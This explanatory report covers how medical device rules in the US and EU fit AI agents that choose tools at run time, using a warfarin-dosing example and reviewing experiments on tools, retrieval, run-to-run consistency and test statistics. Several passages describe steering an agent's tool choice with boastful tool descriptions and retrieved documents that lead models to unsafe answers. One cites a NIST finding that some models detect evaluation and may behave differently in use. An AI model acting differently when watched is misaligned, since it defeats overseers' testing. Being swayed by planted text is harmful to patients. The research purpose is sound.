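# Regulating AI agents whose behaviour depends on the tools they choose

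## How tool-choosing agents work and what device regulation asks of a product

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans several steps towards a goal and calls other programs, known as tools, to carry them out. Tools include databases, calculators, search services and sometimes other AI models. Medical device regulation sets the conditions for selling a product for diagnosing or treating patients, and the maker's duties afterwards. Typically, an outside reviewer examines the product before it goes on sale, and the maker must then control any changes the maker makes later. Agents complicate this arrangement because they work out part of their procedure only when a patient's case arrives.

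Medical agents are a young technology. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of them, on tasks such as reading medical images, analysing health records and checking drug safety. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert panels. Even so, in August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the agency sets no policy but asks the public questions, some of them about software that plans several steps and uses external tools.

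### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around it, which developers call the orchestration layer, does the rest. When a case arrives, the orchestration layer gives the model the manufacturer's instructions, the details of the case and the tool catalogue, which lists each tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does and the inputs it needs. The model then writes either an answer, which ends the run, or a request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If it writes a request, the orchestration layer runs the tool, adds the result to the text and gives the whole text back to the model. This loop continues until the model answers or reaches the manufacturer's step limit. The record of calls, inputs and results is called the trace.

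This loop is a large part of what separates an agent from a chatbot. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if, for example, its intermediate outputs shape its later steps or it calls outside tools and databases dynamically. A general-purpose model that only answers a medical question does not qualify.

A fictional hospital agent proposes doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a doctor makes the final decision. The margin for error is narrow, and a patient may have a stroke on too little warfarin or bleed on too much. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. Many other medicines raise or lower the INR. The agent has four tools: a patient record lookup, a dose calculator, a drug-interaction database and a guideline search.

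Suppose the patient is a woman of 74 who takes 5 mg a day for an irregular heartbeat. Her latest INR is 2.3, inside her target range of 2 to 3. Yesterday another doctor prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. A good run might go like this:

1. The agent calls the patient record lookup and gets back her age, current dose, INR history and list of medicines.
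2. The new antibiotic is on the list, so the agent sends both drug names to the interaction database, which returns a warning of serious bleeding risk.
3. It searches the guidelines for what to do about this combination, and finds a hospital protocol that advises a lower dose and another blood test within days.
4. It runs the dose calculator with an adjustment for the interaction.
5. It proposes the lower dose and the early blood test, and gives the reason.

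Now suppose the same agent looks up the record, sees an INR in the target range, goes straight to the calculator and proposes that she stay on 5 mg. Every tool has worked as its maker specified, and the calculator gave the right answer for the inputs it received. The proposal is dangerous because the agent skipped a tool call.

This is run-time selection, meaning that the agent itself chooses which tools to call and which documents to use in a particular case. Fan and colleagues write that the reliability of such a workflow depends on choosing the right tools, on interpreting their outputs correctly and on how well the tools perform. A manufacturer who tests the four tools one by one has covered only the last of these. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of agents that analyse tissue samples, makes a similar point about liability. It notes that developers may be able to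 validate tools separately, but that responsibility for the combined workflow remains unresolved.

The manufacturer could prevent this particular omission by having the orchestration layer block any dose until the trace contains a query to the interaction database, and a careful manufacturer would probably do so. But such a rule only prevents omissions that somebody foresaw. A manufacturer who hard-codes every step ends up with a fixed program and loses the flexibility that was the reason for using an agent.

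Even with only four tools and a limit of six calls per case, there are 5,461 possible sequences of tool names (the sum of 4⁰, 4¹ and so on up to 4⁶). Most make no sense and will never occur. But the count ignores the inputs to each call, and an interaction query that leaves out the antibiotic is no better than no query. Experiments are needed to find out how often real agents take the bad path and what makes them do so.

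The guideline search adds a complication because it works by retrieval, fetching documents while the system runs and giving them to the model as input. In a common design, the manufacturer splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When the agent writes a query, the search program ranks the passages by how closely they match it and returns the top few. The passages the model reads therefore depend on the wording of the query, the ranking method and the contents of the index. If the index holds both the 2021 and the 2026 version of the hospital's warfarin protocol, a slightly different query may return the old one. Fan and colleagues warn that retrieval alone does not ensure accuracy or safety, because the result still depends on the quality, relevance and age of the source and on the model reading it correctly.

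The warfarin agent can do all this without learning. Its model's parameters can stay the same from the day of sale, and its behaviour will still differ from case to case. It may also differ between two runs of the same case, because most language models generate text partly at random.

The behaviour of earlier medical AI was easier to define in advance. Fan and colleagues give the example of an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease in primary care, which followed a predefined path to a predefined diagnosis. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, draws a similar contrast. It describes older AI models as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. Products built on generative AI, which produces new text or images, may give different outputs for the same input, rely on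 models that change rapidly and often, and query other models that are not medical devices.

### Three sources of changed behaviour

If the warfarin agent starts proposing different doses from the ones it proposed in testing, the change could have three causes, which call for quite different remedies.

An agent can choose different tools from one case to the next while its authorised configuration (the model, prompts, tool catalogue, document index and safeguards that a reviewer assessed before sale) stays the same. The choice may differ because a patient's record is longer, because a doctor phrased the request differently, or by chance. This is run-time selection, and it happens in every case the agent handles.

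Or the manufacturer may have changed one of the agent's many parts. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the discussion paper, lists the underlying model, the prompts, the retrieval strategy, the guardrails, the orchestration logic and the user interface. A change that looks trivial, such as rewriting one sentence of the interaction database's description in the tool catalogue, may alter how often the agent consults the database, even though the database itself is unchanged.

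The third possibility is that somebody else changed something. The warfarin agent depends on at least three outside parties:

- The supplier of the interaction database may downgrade a warning from "serious" to "moderate", or change the format of its replies.
- The supplier of the foundation model, the large general model on which the manufacturer built the agent, may replace it with a newer version.
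- The hospital may add a protocol to the document index, or switch to a laboratory system that reports results differently.

FDA observes that application developers and foundation model developers are usually different companies, and that the models are not generally intended for use as medical devices. The company responsible for the warfarin agent may therefore have no control over the model, which is the agent's most important part. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect a supplier's model update and respond to it.

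A doctor who sees a dose that doesn't account for the antibiotic cannot tell from the dose alone whether the agent skipped the interaction check by chance, because the manufacturer edited a tool description last week, or because the model supplier released an update overnight. Finding out requires the trace, a record of which version of each component was running, and probably a batch of repeated runs.

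The boundaries between these categories are also not firm. If the manufacturer has a contract that holds the foundation model at one version, an update reaches patients only when the manufacturer adopts it, so it is a manufacturer's change. Without such a contract, the same update is a change made by others. When the hospital adds a protocol and the agent retrieves it the next day, the trace shows ordinary run-time selection, although the hospital's edit to the index caused the retrieval.

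### What device regulation asks

Device regulation rests on four ideas, which are easiest to see in a simpler product, such as a warfarin calculator with one formula, a few input boxes and no language model.

A product's intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law) is what the manufacturer says it is for, such as calculating maintenance doses for adults who already take warfarin. This statement determines, among other things, how risky the product is considered to be and what evidence the manufacturer must provide. In premarket review, a regulator or other assessor examines the product before it may go on sale. FDA says its proposed testing aims to find out whether a device "performs as intended before reaching patients". Change control is the set of rules for later alterations. If the manufacturer wants a new formula, for example, it must assess the effect, test again and, where the change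 is important enough, go back to the reviewer. Post-market surveillance means collecting and acting on evidence about safety and performance once the product is in use.

For the calculator, the four work well together. Every copy runs the same formula, so a test of one copy is a test of all of them, and change control keeps that true over time. If one hospital reports a fault, every other hospital's copy has it too, and the manufacturer can reproduce it by entering the same numbers. The whole arrangement depends on the product in use being the one the reviewer examined, which is easy to take for granted with a calculator.

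The assumption fails in several ways for the warfarin agent. Its intended use is harder to define because an agent that can search guidelines can give a fluent answer about a different blood thinner, on which nobody tested it. FDA concedes that uncertainty about the limits of a generative device's output can make it difficult to confirm the bounds of its intended use. Premarket tests cover only some of the paths the agent might take. Change control starts only when there is a change, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that US quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, while a generative device may drift without any discrete modification. Surveillance is also harder, because a complaint that the agent proposed a bad dose is hard to use without the agent's trace. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds existing governance documents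 fairly clear that manufacturers should supply traceability and post-market evidence, but far less specific about how to turn an agent's traces into something an assessor can review.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) puts the complaint more strongly, saying that approval in both the United States and Europe "was designed for a frozen artifact". That overstates it somewhat, because device law has long had procedures for products that change. According to Covington, the first predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer carry out specified later changes without a new application, appeared as early as 2020. In all these procedures, somebody decides on a change and writes it down. This works for the manufacturer's own changes but much less well for a supplier's unannounced update, and it is not obvious that the procedures apply at all when an agent skips a database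 call on a particular run.

One could reasonably argue that run-time selection is not a change to the product, because the reviewer examined a product that selects tools and it still does so. FDA's discussion paper leans this way. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, it contemplates testing the finished product in the configuration that users will receive, rather than testing the underlying model by itself. On that view, premarket review covers the agent's choices, but only if the tests were broad enough to include them. Even broad tests don't address later updates by outside suppliers, which can change the product so much that last year's tests no longer describe it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a single evaluation before deployment soon goes out of date, and recommends testing again whenever models, tool interfaces or policies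 change. To follow that recommendation, someone must first know that a change has occurred.

We therefore need to identify which of the three sources of changed behaviour each legal instrument covers: run-time tool selection, changes by the manufacturer, or changes by others.

### The three legal regimes

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives FDA authority over medical devices, and FDA scales its oversight to a product's risk, intended use and technology. The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs devices with or without AI, and requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by public authorities, to assess most of the AI software it covers. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems in every sector according to risk, and classifies an AI-based medical device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it.

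Not every hospital agent is a device. Hall Render notes, for example, that care coordination and clinical documentation may fall outside FDA's jurisdiction. An agent that proposes a drug dose for a named patient is much closer to the products that device law mainly covers, and in the warfarin example it is assumed to count as a device in both the US and Europe.

As Covington reads the discussion paper, FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that the AI Act does not define "agent", since it regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They add that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, both the model and the system are regulated, and different companies may be responsible for each.

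The European rules are also changing. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the AI Act and the MDR apply to the same device in parallel. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for such products to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a further reform that would make device law the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

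## Experiments on how tools and retrieved documents change an agent's behaviour

Even when its model stays the same, the warfarin agent can go wrong because of its tools, its documents or chance. Researchers can estimate how much each matters by keeping the model fixed and varying what surrounds it. These factors may affect accuracy (whether the answer is right), safety (whether it could hurt someone) or only the route (which tools the agent calls, and in what order). A different route is often harmless, because several sequences of calls can lead to the same correct answer.

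### The same model with and without tools

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) reports an early clinical test comparing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with an agent built on it. The agent had tools to measure tumours on scans, predict mutations from tissue slides, search the web and a database of cancer mutations, and do arithmetic. It also retrieved passages from about 6,800 medical documents. For 20 simulated cancer patients, the researchers listed 109 statements that complete treatment plans should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, and the agent supplied 87.2%.

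Ferber and colleagues measured completeness, although they call this a gain in accuracy. Four medical experts rated 223 of the agent's 245 statements correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful, but the comparison with GPT-4 alone covers only completeness, so it doesn't show whether the tools made harmful statements rarer. The researchers also added tools and documents together, so their effects can't be separated. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 alone could not measure the scans and therefore had less information.

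The agent needed 64 tool calls to solve all the cases. It made 56 of them (87.5%) successfully and left out the other 8, the same kind of mistake as skipping the warfarin interaction check. With the same tools, Meta's Llama-3 70B completed only 39.1% of the required calls, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. A manufacturer that changes an agent's model could therefore cause it to miss most of the tool calls it needs, even if the tool catalogue stays the same.

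The 2026 review *Precision oncology* still counted this experiment as the only direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in cancer care. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* treats it as evidence of technical feasibility, not of clinical effectiveness. That seems right, because the experiment used 20 invented patients and a model that is now several generations old.

Calculators give the clearest gains. According to another 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Goodell and colleagues gave agents calculators built for specific clinical formulas. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents built on Meta's LLaMA, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on OpenAI's GPT. Retrieval alone, or letting the model write and run its own code, helped less. This is a good argument for giving the warfarin agent a dose calculator, although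 even the GPT agents still made some errors with the right calculator.

On broader clinical tasks, newer experiments have found much smaller gains. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-4 on its own with the same model inside OpenManus, an open-source agent program that can browse the web, run code and edit files. In one simulation, the model questions a patient played by software and then makes a diagnosis. Llama-4 alone was right in 51.4% of cases and the basic agent in 48.1%. Instructing the agent to act as a physician's assistant raised its score to 56.5%, and further encouraging it to use tools raised it to 60.3%. Neither improvement on Llama-4 alone was statistically significant. On 862 hard multiple-choice questions, the agent scored 30.3% and Llama-4 alone 23.2%, a statistically significant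 difference, but the agent processed about 100 times as much text per question.

The results probably differ because the cancer cases depended on scans and slides that GPT-4 could not examine without tools, whereas a multiple-choice question already contains most of the facts. A warfarin agent is closer to the cancer agent in this respect, because without its record lookup it would have no information about the antibiotic.

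Some researchers remove one tool at a time to measure more precisely what each contributes. In *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a set of questions about CT scans, removing the measurement tool lowered the agent's score by 16.2 percentage points overall and by 24.1 points on questions that required medical reasoning. Its score on recognition questions, however, rose from 50.1% to 57.1%, because the model went back to looking at the image. *HeartAgent* (2026), which presents a cardiology agent and tests it on hospital records, found milder effects. Removing access to websites lowered the agent's diagnostic performance by 3.6% in relative terms, removing its repository of past cases by 4.6%, and removing its curated knowledge base by 9.5%.

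*How to "train" a surgeon?* (November 2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving five models the same instructions for interpreting surgical scenes and changing only whether tools were available. With tools, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, improved on all seven measures. Lingshu-32B got better at detecting surgical instruments (from 0.4 to 10.1 on a 100-point scale) but worse at locating them (from 2.4 to zero). These scores are all very low, so the experiment provides little evidence about useful surgical software, but it confirms that the same tools can help one model and partly hinder another.

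Average scores can also hide questions that a model gets wrong only when it has tools. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, compared which questions each model answered correctly with and without a simulator. Overall, tools helped the stronger models and harmed weaker ones. But among the questions where the simulator returned the least text, GPT-5.2 lost half of the answers it had got right without tools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet lost 9.1%. A premarket test that reports only the average would miss these losses, which might matter a great deal to a patient whose case the model would have handled correctly without tools.

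Tools still greatly improve recent models' accuracy when the task requires looking things up. In *AgentHop* (2026), which asks questions about networks of scientific papers, GPT-5.3 codex answered 48.6% correctly without tools and 82.5% with seven tools. When the researchers removed keyword search, the model had to follow references from one paper to the next instead of searching by topic, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points.

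### Tool names, descriptions and order

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, and a small edit to one can redirect its choice almost completely. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 258 requests that a single tool call could satisfy, each with two copies of the right tool. The copies differed only in a digit at the end of the name and, in most tests, in the wording of the description.

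Order alone strongly affected which tool a model used. When both descriptions were identical, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of requests and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, never used the second copy correctly. The researchers therefore ran every later test in both orders, 516 cases in total. They then added a sentence to one description, calling the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urging the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one. Ten models shared this general preference for assertive wording but differed on subtler edits. For instance, adding that Google had developed the tool swayed GPT-4.1 but not Qwen.

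GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% of requests handled correctly when the descriptions matched to 78.9% after the boastful sentence was added. This is unsurprising, since the edit changed only which tool the agent chose, and either of the two identical tools gives the right result.

The competing tools in a hospital's catalogue would differ. Suppose the warfarin agent can reach two interaction databases, and the supplier of the less complete one writes the more assertive description. If the agent's preference shifted as far as GPT-4.1's did, it would send most of its queries to the less complete database, making it less accurate and possibly less safe. A manufacturer can reduce this danger by writing all the descriptions itself and offering only one tool for each job.

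More recent evidence on milder changes to tools is reassuring. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Most models did about as well as before when the researchers altered naming conventions and data formats in the tool interfaces, without adding rival tools or advertising. They also coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. Rewording the user's instructions without changing their meaning reduced performance more, and the effect varied widely between models.

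These findings are compatible. An agent will probably find its only suitable tool under a new name, but it may choose between two near-equivalents on trivial grounds. Neither experiment shows how an edited description affects a check in the middle of a longer case. Faghih and colleagues used single requests that plainly called for a tool, but in the interaction check the doctor asks for a dose, and the agent has to realise by itself that it should query the database first.

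### Altered and outdated documents

Most controlled studies of retrieval and safety use harmful requests, such as questions about making weapons or committing fraud, and define safety as declining to help. Declining a request differs from proposing a safe dose, but these studies are still relevant to regulators, who need to know whether a model that behaves safely when tested by itself will still do so once it has documents to read.

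*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, a search program fetched five paragraphs from Wikipedia and the researchers told the model to answer from them. Another AI model judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

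Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time even when the retrieved documents contained no harmful answer, as was the case for 94.7% of the sets. Sometimes the model put harmless material to harmful use, such as turning an article on how police track vehicles into advice for avoiding pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction to rely on the documents and added harmful knowledge of its own. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked on their own, and that a request to summarise sources is different enough that the training doesn't carry over. The effect varied a lot by model. With safe documents, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

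Retrieval can make an agent more accurate but less safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia or with the open web. With Wikipedia, the small model LLaMA 3.2 improved from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 on factual questions. Its refusal rate on one test of requests involving social bias fell from 80% to 50%. The researchers conclude that safety reminders in the prompt fail to solve the problem, but their results are more mixed. A reminder brought LLaMA's refusal rate on that test back up to 78%, while on one of the harm tests it had no effect on a web-searching agent built on Mistral.

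*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a follow-up from September 2026, only partly confirmed that harmless documents make models less safe. It removed the search program from the experiment and gave documents directly to five open models of modest size. Each of 346 harmful questions came with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, or with random harmless documents. Every model gave the most unsafe responses when the document contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave unsafe responses at roughly the same rate as without documents or less often, Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5 clearly more often. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, so a longer input is not enough to cause the problem.

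The safe-document effect therefore seems to occur in some models but not others, so a manufacturer would have to test its own combination. The follow-up also leaves out medical advice, and it excludes all commercial models because the questions would have broken their suppliers' terms of service.

Past cases can have a similar effect on an agent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that save records of earlier tasks and retrieve them later. Some harmless records changed an agent's response from safe to unsafe, because they described how to carry out an action and the agent then took that action in a setting where it was dangerous. A hospital agent that retrieves its own earlier dosing cases might conceivably repeat a dose that is unsafe for an exceptional patient.

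Indira Saravanan and Fraser also asked their models 1,000 harmless factual questions, and accuracy depended heavily on the documents supplied. Gemma-3-12B answered 5.3% correctly without documents and 90.1% when it had one containing the answer. When the researchers mixed in distracting documents and limited the useful evidence, it answered 30.2% correctly. The other four models followed the same pattern.

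None of these retrieval experiments varied the age of a document, so they don't directly test the problem of the 2021 and 2026 warfarin protocols. But a model that gets nearly all its correct answers from the document it is given will probably repeat an old document as readily as a new one, unless something in the text or the manufacturer's instructions prompts it to check the date. The closest clinical evidence comes from *DeepTumorVQA*, which added 10% noise to the measurements its agent received. The agent used its tool properly, but its accuracy on measurement questions fell from 65% to 40% because the tool's output was wrong.

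### Repeated runs of the same case

Two runs of an agent can differ even when every tool, description and document stays the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, which produced 1,140 traces. The tools were simulations that always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

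Yagubyan measured the similarity of two traces by counting the tool names one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from one. The good warfarin run called four tools (record, interactions, guidelines, calculator) and the bad run called two (record, calculator). Turning the good run into the bad one takes two deletions, so their similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The average across all tasks was 0.87, so the agents usually called the same tools in the same order. The inputs they wrote for the tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69 on a different measure, and the final wording almost never matched.

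Agents made more mistakes when their tool sequences varied more. When the similarity between an agent's sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Variation in the inputs had no significant link to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that a manufacturer could use the stability of the tool sequence as an easy warning sign, without knowing the right answers.

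There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to medicine. First, the scoring counted a run as incorrect if it left out a required tool, so part of the link between varying sequences and failure comes from how failure was defined. Second, input variations that are harmless in office tasks, such as writing a name in capitals or phrasing a search differently, may not be harmless elsewhere, and leaving the antibiotic out of the interaction query would also count as an input variation.

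Larger and newer models still give inconsistent results when they repeat a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness turned off wherever the supplier allowed it. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Outcome consistency was modest for every model, including those from 2026, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. The agents tended to pick similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can approach a task in more ways.

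*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, repeated the whole benchmark three times for two models. The average success rate hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. These stable averages don't show whether each model solved the same cases every time. An agent that always solves the same 80 cases out of 100 will have a similar average to one that has an 80% chance on every case. A manufacturer can find the first agent's 20 bad cases and warn doctors about them, but a doctor who sees a good answer from the second agent today has no assurance of a good answer about the same patient tomorrow.

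Manufacturers can reduce variation between runs through training. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for giving logically consistent responses across runs. This reduced one measure of variation by up to 30.9% on a customer-service benchmark and up to 50.5% on another test of tool use. Variation fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and task performance improved in all eight. However, cases that require more tools may remain harder. When Ferber and colleagues repeated their cancer cases with patients of different ages, sexes and origins, the number of tools required was the main source of variation in performance.

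### From test results to patients

The largest recent clinical experiment, reported in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to hospital conditions. The researchers built an agent called MIRA that orders tests, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions inside an isolated copy of a hospital record system. They ran it on 574 past emergency cases covering eight diseases. On a subset of 311, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, against 78.1% for board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. One physician checked its prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions.

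This is impressive, and much stronger evidence than results from 20 invented cancer patients. But the main comparison is between MIRA and doctors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any tool or document. Another language model played the patients from written notes, and its answers were tidier than those a frightened person in an emergency department might give. The doctors also worked through the researchers' interface rather than in their usual surroundings.

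There is still little evidence from live clinical use. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess task performance more consistently than the reliability of the process or the effect on clinical work.

Even a precise experimental result does not give a rate of harm. In the cancer experiment, 6 of 245 statements (2.4%) were potentially harmful, but those six could have come from one patient's case or from six. Estimating injuries would also require knowing how often real patients resemble the test cases, how often a doctor notices the bad advice, and how often following it does damage. The size of an effect in a test is also a poor guide to its importance. A seven-to-one preference between identical tools might harm nobody, while an agent that skips an interaction check once in 500 cases could injure several patients a year in a large hospital network, even though most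 of these experiments would barely detect the omission.

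## What testing before release and monitoring after it can show

An agent that skips an interaction check once in 500 cases will complete a 100-case test without skipping one about four times out of five. A manufacturer can use simple arithmetic to calculate how many cases it needs to find such failures, before and after release.

### How much of an agent's behaviour tests cover

Suppose the warfarin agent grows to eight tools and can make up to five calls per case. There are then 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,448 possible tool sequences. A manufacturer with 3,000 test cases could try only 8% of them, even if every case followed a different sequence.

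In practice agents never use most of these sequences. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions. The ten runs of a question produced an average of only 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Agents also rely heavily on a few tools. *GenericAgent* (2026) found that four of the dozens of tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounted for 92% of the calls it counted.

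Testing an agent's usual behaviour is therefore quite feasible. It is harder to test routes that are rare in a test set but common enough to matter across a hospital network. Say 1% of the warfarin agent's patients are about to have surgery, so the agent must look up a protocol for pausing the drug. A random sample of 3,000 cases will include about 30 of these patients. Suppose the agent handles all 30 correctly.

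If the true failure rate on this route is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. Drug safety specialists approximate the bound with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases and here gives 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Surgical patients are also a subgroup, so the rule applies to them.

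After 3,000 tests without a failure, the manufacturer can put the agent's overall failure rate below about 0.1%, but the agent may still fail nearly one in ten surgical patients. In a network that handles 100,000 cases a year, 1,000 of them surgical, that would mean up to 95 failures among the surgical patients. If the agent failed 5% of surgical patients, the 30 surgical cases in the test would still show no failures 21% of the time.

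### Choosing test cases on purpose

To bring the upper bound on the failure rate for surgical patients down to 1%, the manufacturer needs to test about 300 of them with no failures. A random sample would need about 30,000 cases to include that many, but the manufacturer can pick 300 surgical patients from old records instead. To estimate the overall failure rate, it must then weight each group's result by that group's share of all patients. If the agent fails 0.2% of ordinary patients and 4% of surgical ones, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 4%, or about 0.24%. Without the weights, a test set in which a tenth of the patients await surgery would give 0.58%.

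The manufacturer should choose these cases based on the patients, not the agent's traces. A test set containing only runs in which the agent consulted the surgical protocol would leave out every run in which it should have consulted the protocol but didn't.

If old records include too few suitable patients, the manufacturer may have to create synthetic cases, which tend to be too neat. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to guess whether transcripts of patient visits were real. The clinicians recognised the synthetic ones 86.4% of the time, often because the speakers never interrupted each other.

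Testers can also cause rare events deliberately. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, introduced six kinds of tool failure into public test tasks for clinical agents. Across nine model configurations, agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults, on tasks that the same configuration had solved without them. These results look much worse than those of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who found that agents cope well when tools fail at random. One possible reason is that some of Zhan's faults were ambiguous, such as when the agent could not tell whether a change to a patient's record had gone through. A safeguard that checked what the agent had read and written raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, but a manufacturer that tested only with working tools would have had no reason to add it.

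When nobody knows the right answer to a test case, testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to related cases compare as they should. For example, listing the warfarin patient's medicines in a different order should not change the proposed dose, and adding an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin should never raise it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes early attempts to adapt this and similar methods to agents, but finds no comprehensive framework for handling the randomness of models, tools and surroundings together.

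Targeted tests find only the problems somebody thought to look for. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) also note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep measuring after release, although the methods for this are still immature.

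### Logs and snapshots

Monitoring an agent starts with a record of what it did. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends logging inputs, retrieved sources, tool calls, outputs, versions and decisions.

The warfarin agent's log needs the full text of each query as well as the tool's name, because a query to the interaction database that leaves out the antibiotic has the same tool name as a correct one. The log also needs the database's reply and the text of the retrieved passages, because by the time anyone investigates, the supplier may have changed the entry or the hospital may have replaced the document. It should also record what the doctor decided and which version of the agent was running.

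That last item calls for versioned snapshots. Each snapshot has a version number and contains a saved copy or exact identifier of every part of the agent's configuration. Every trace includes the version number, which changes when, for example, the hospital adds a protocol. An investigator can then sort bad doses by version and rerun an old case on the configuration used at the time.

The manufacturer can't store a copy of a foundation model that another company hosts, and must take the supplier's word that a named version hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check. The researchers send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of one), along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages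 over several requests. They checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes across 29 models. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one model cost 14 cents a year.

Only 23% of the model services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, return these probabilities. The method also shows only that something has changed, which may be just the supplier's hardware. To find out whether the agent has got worse, the manufacturer must rerun its test cases.

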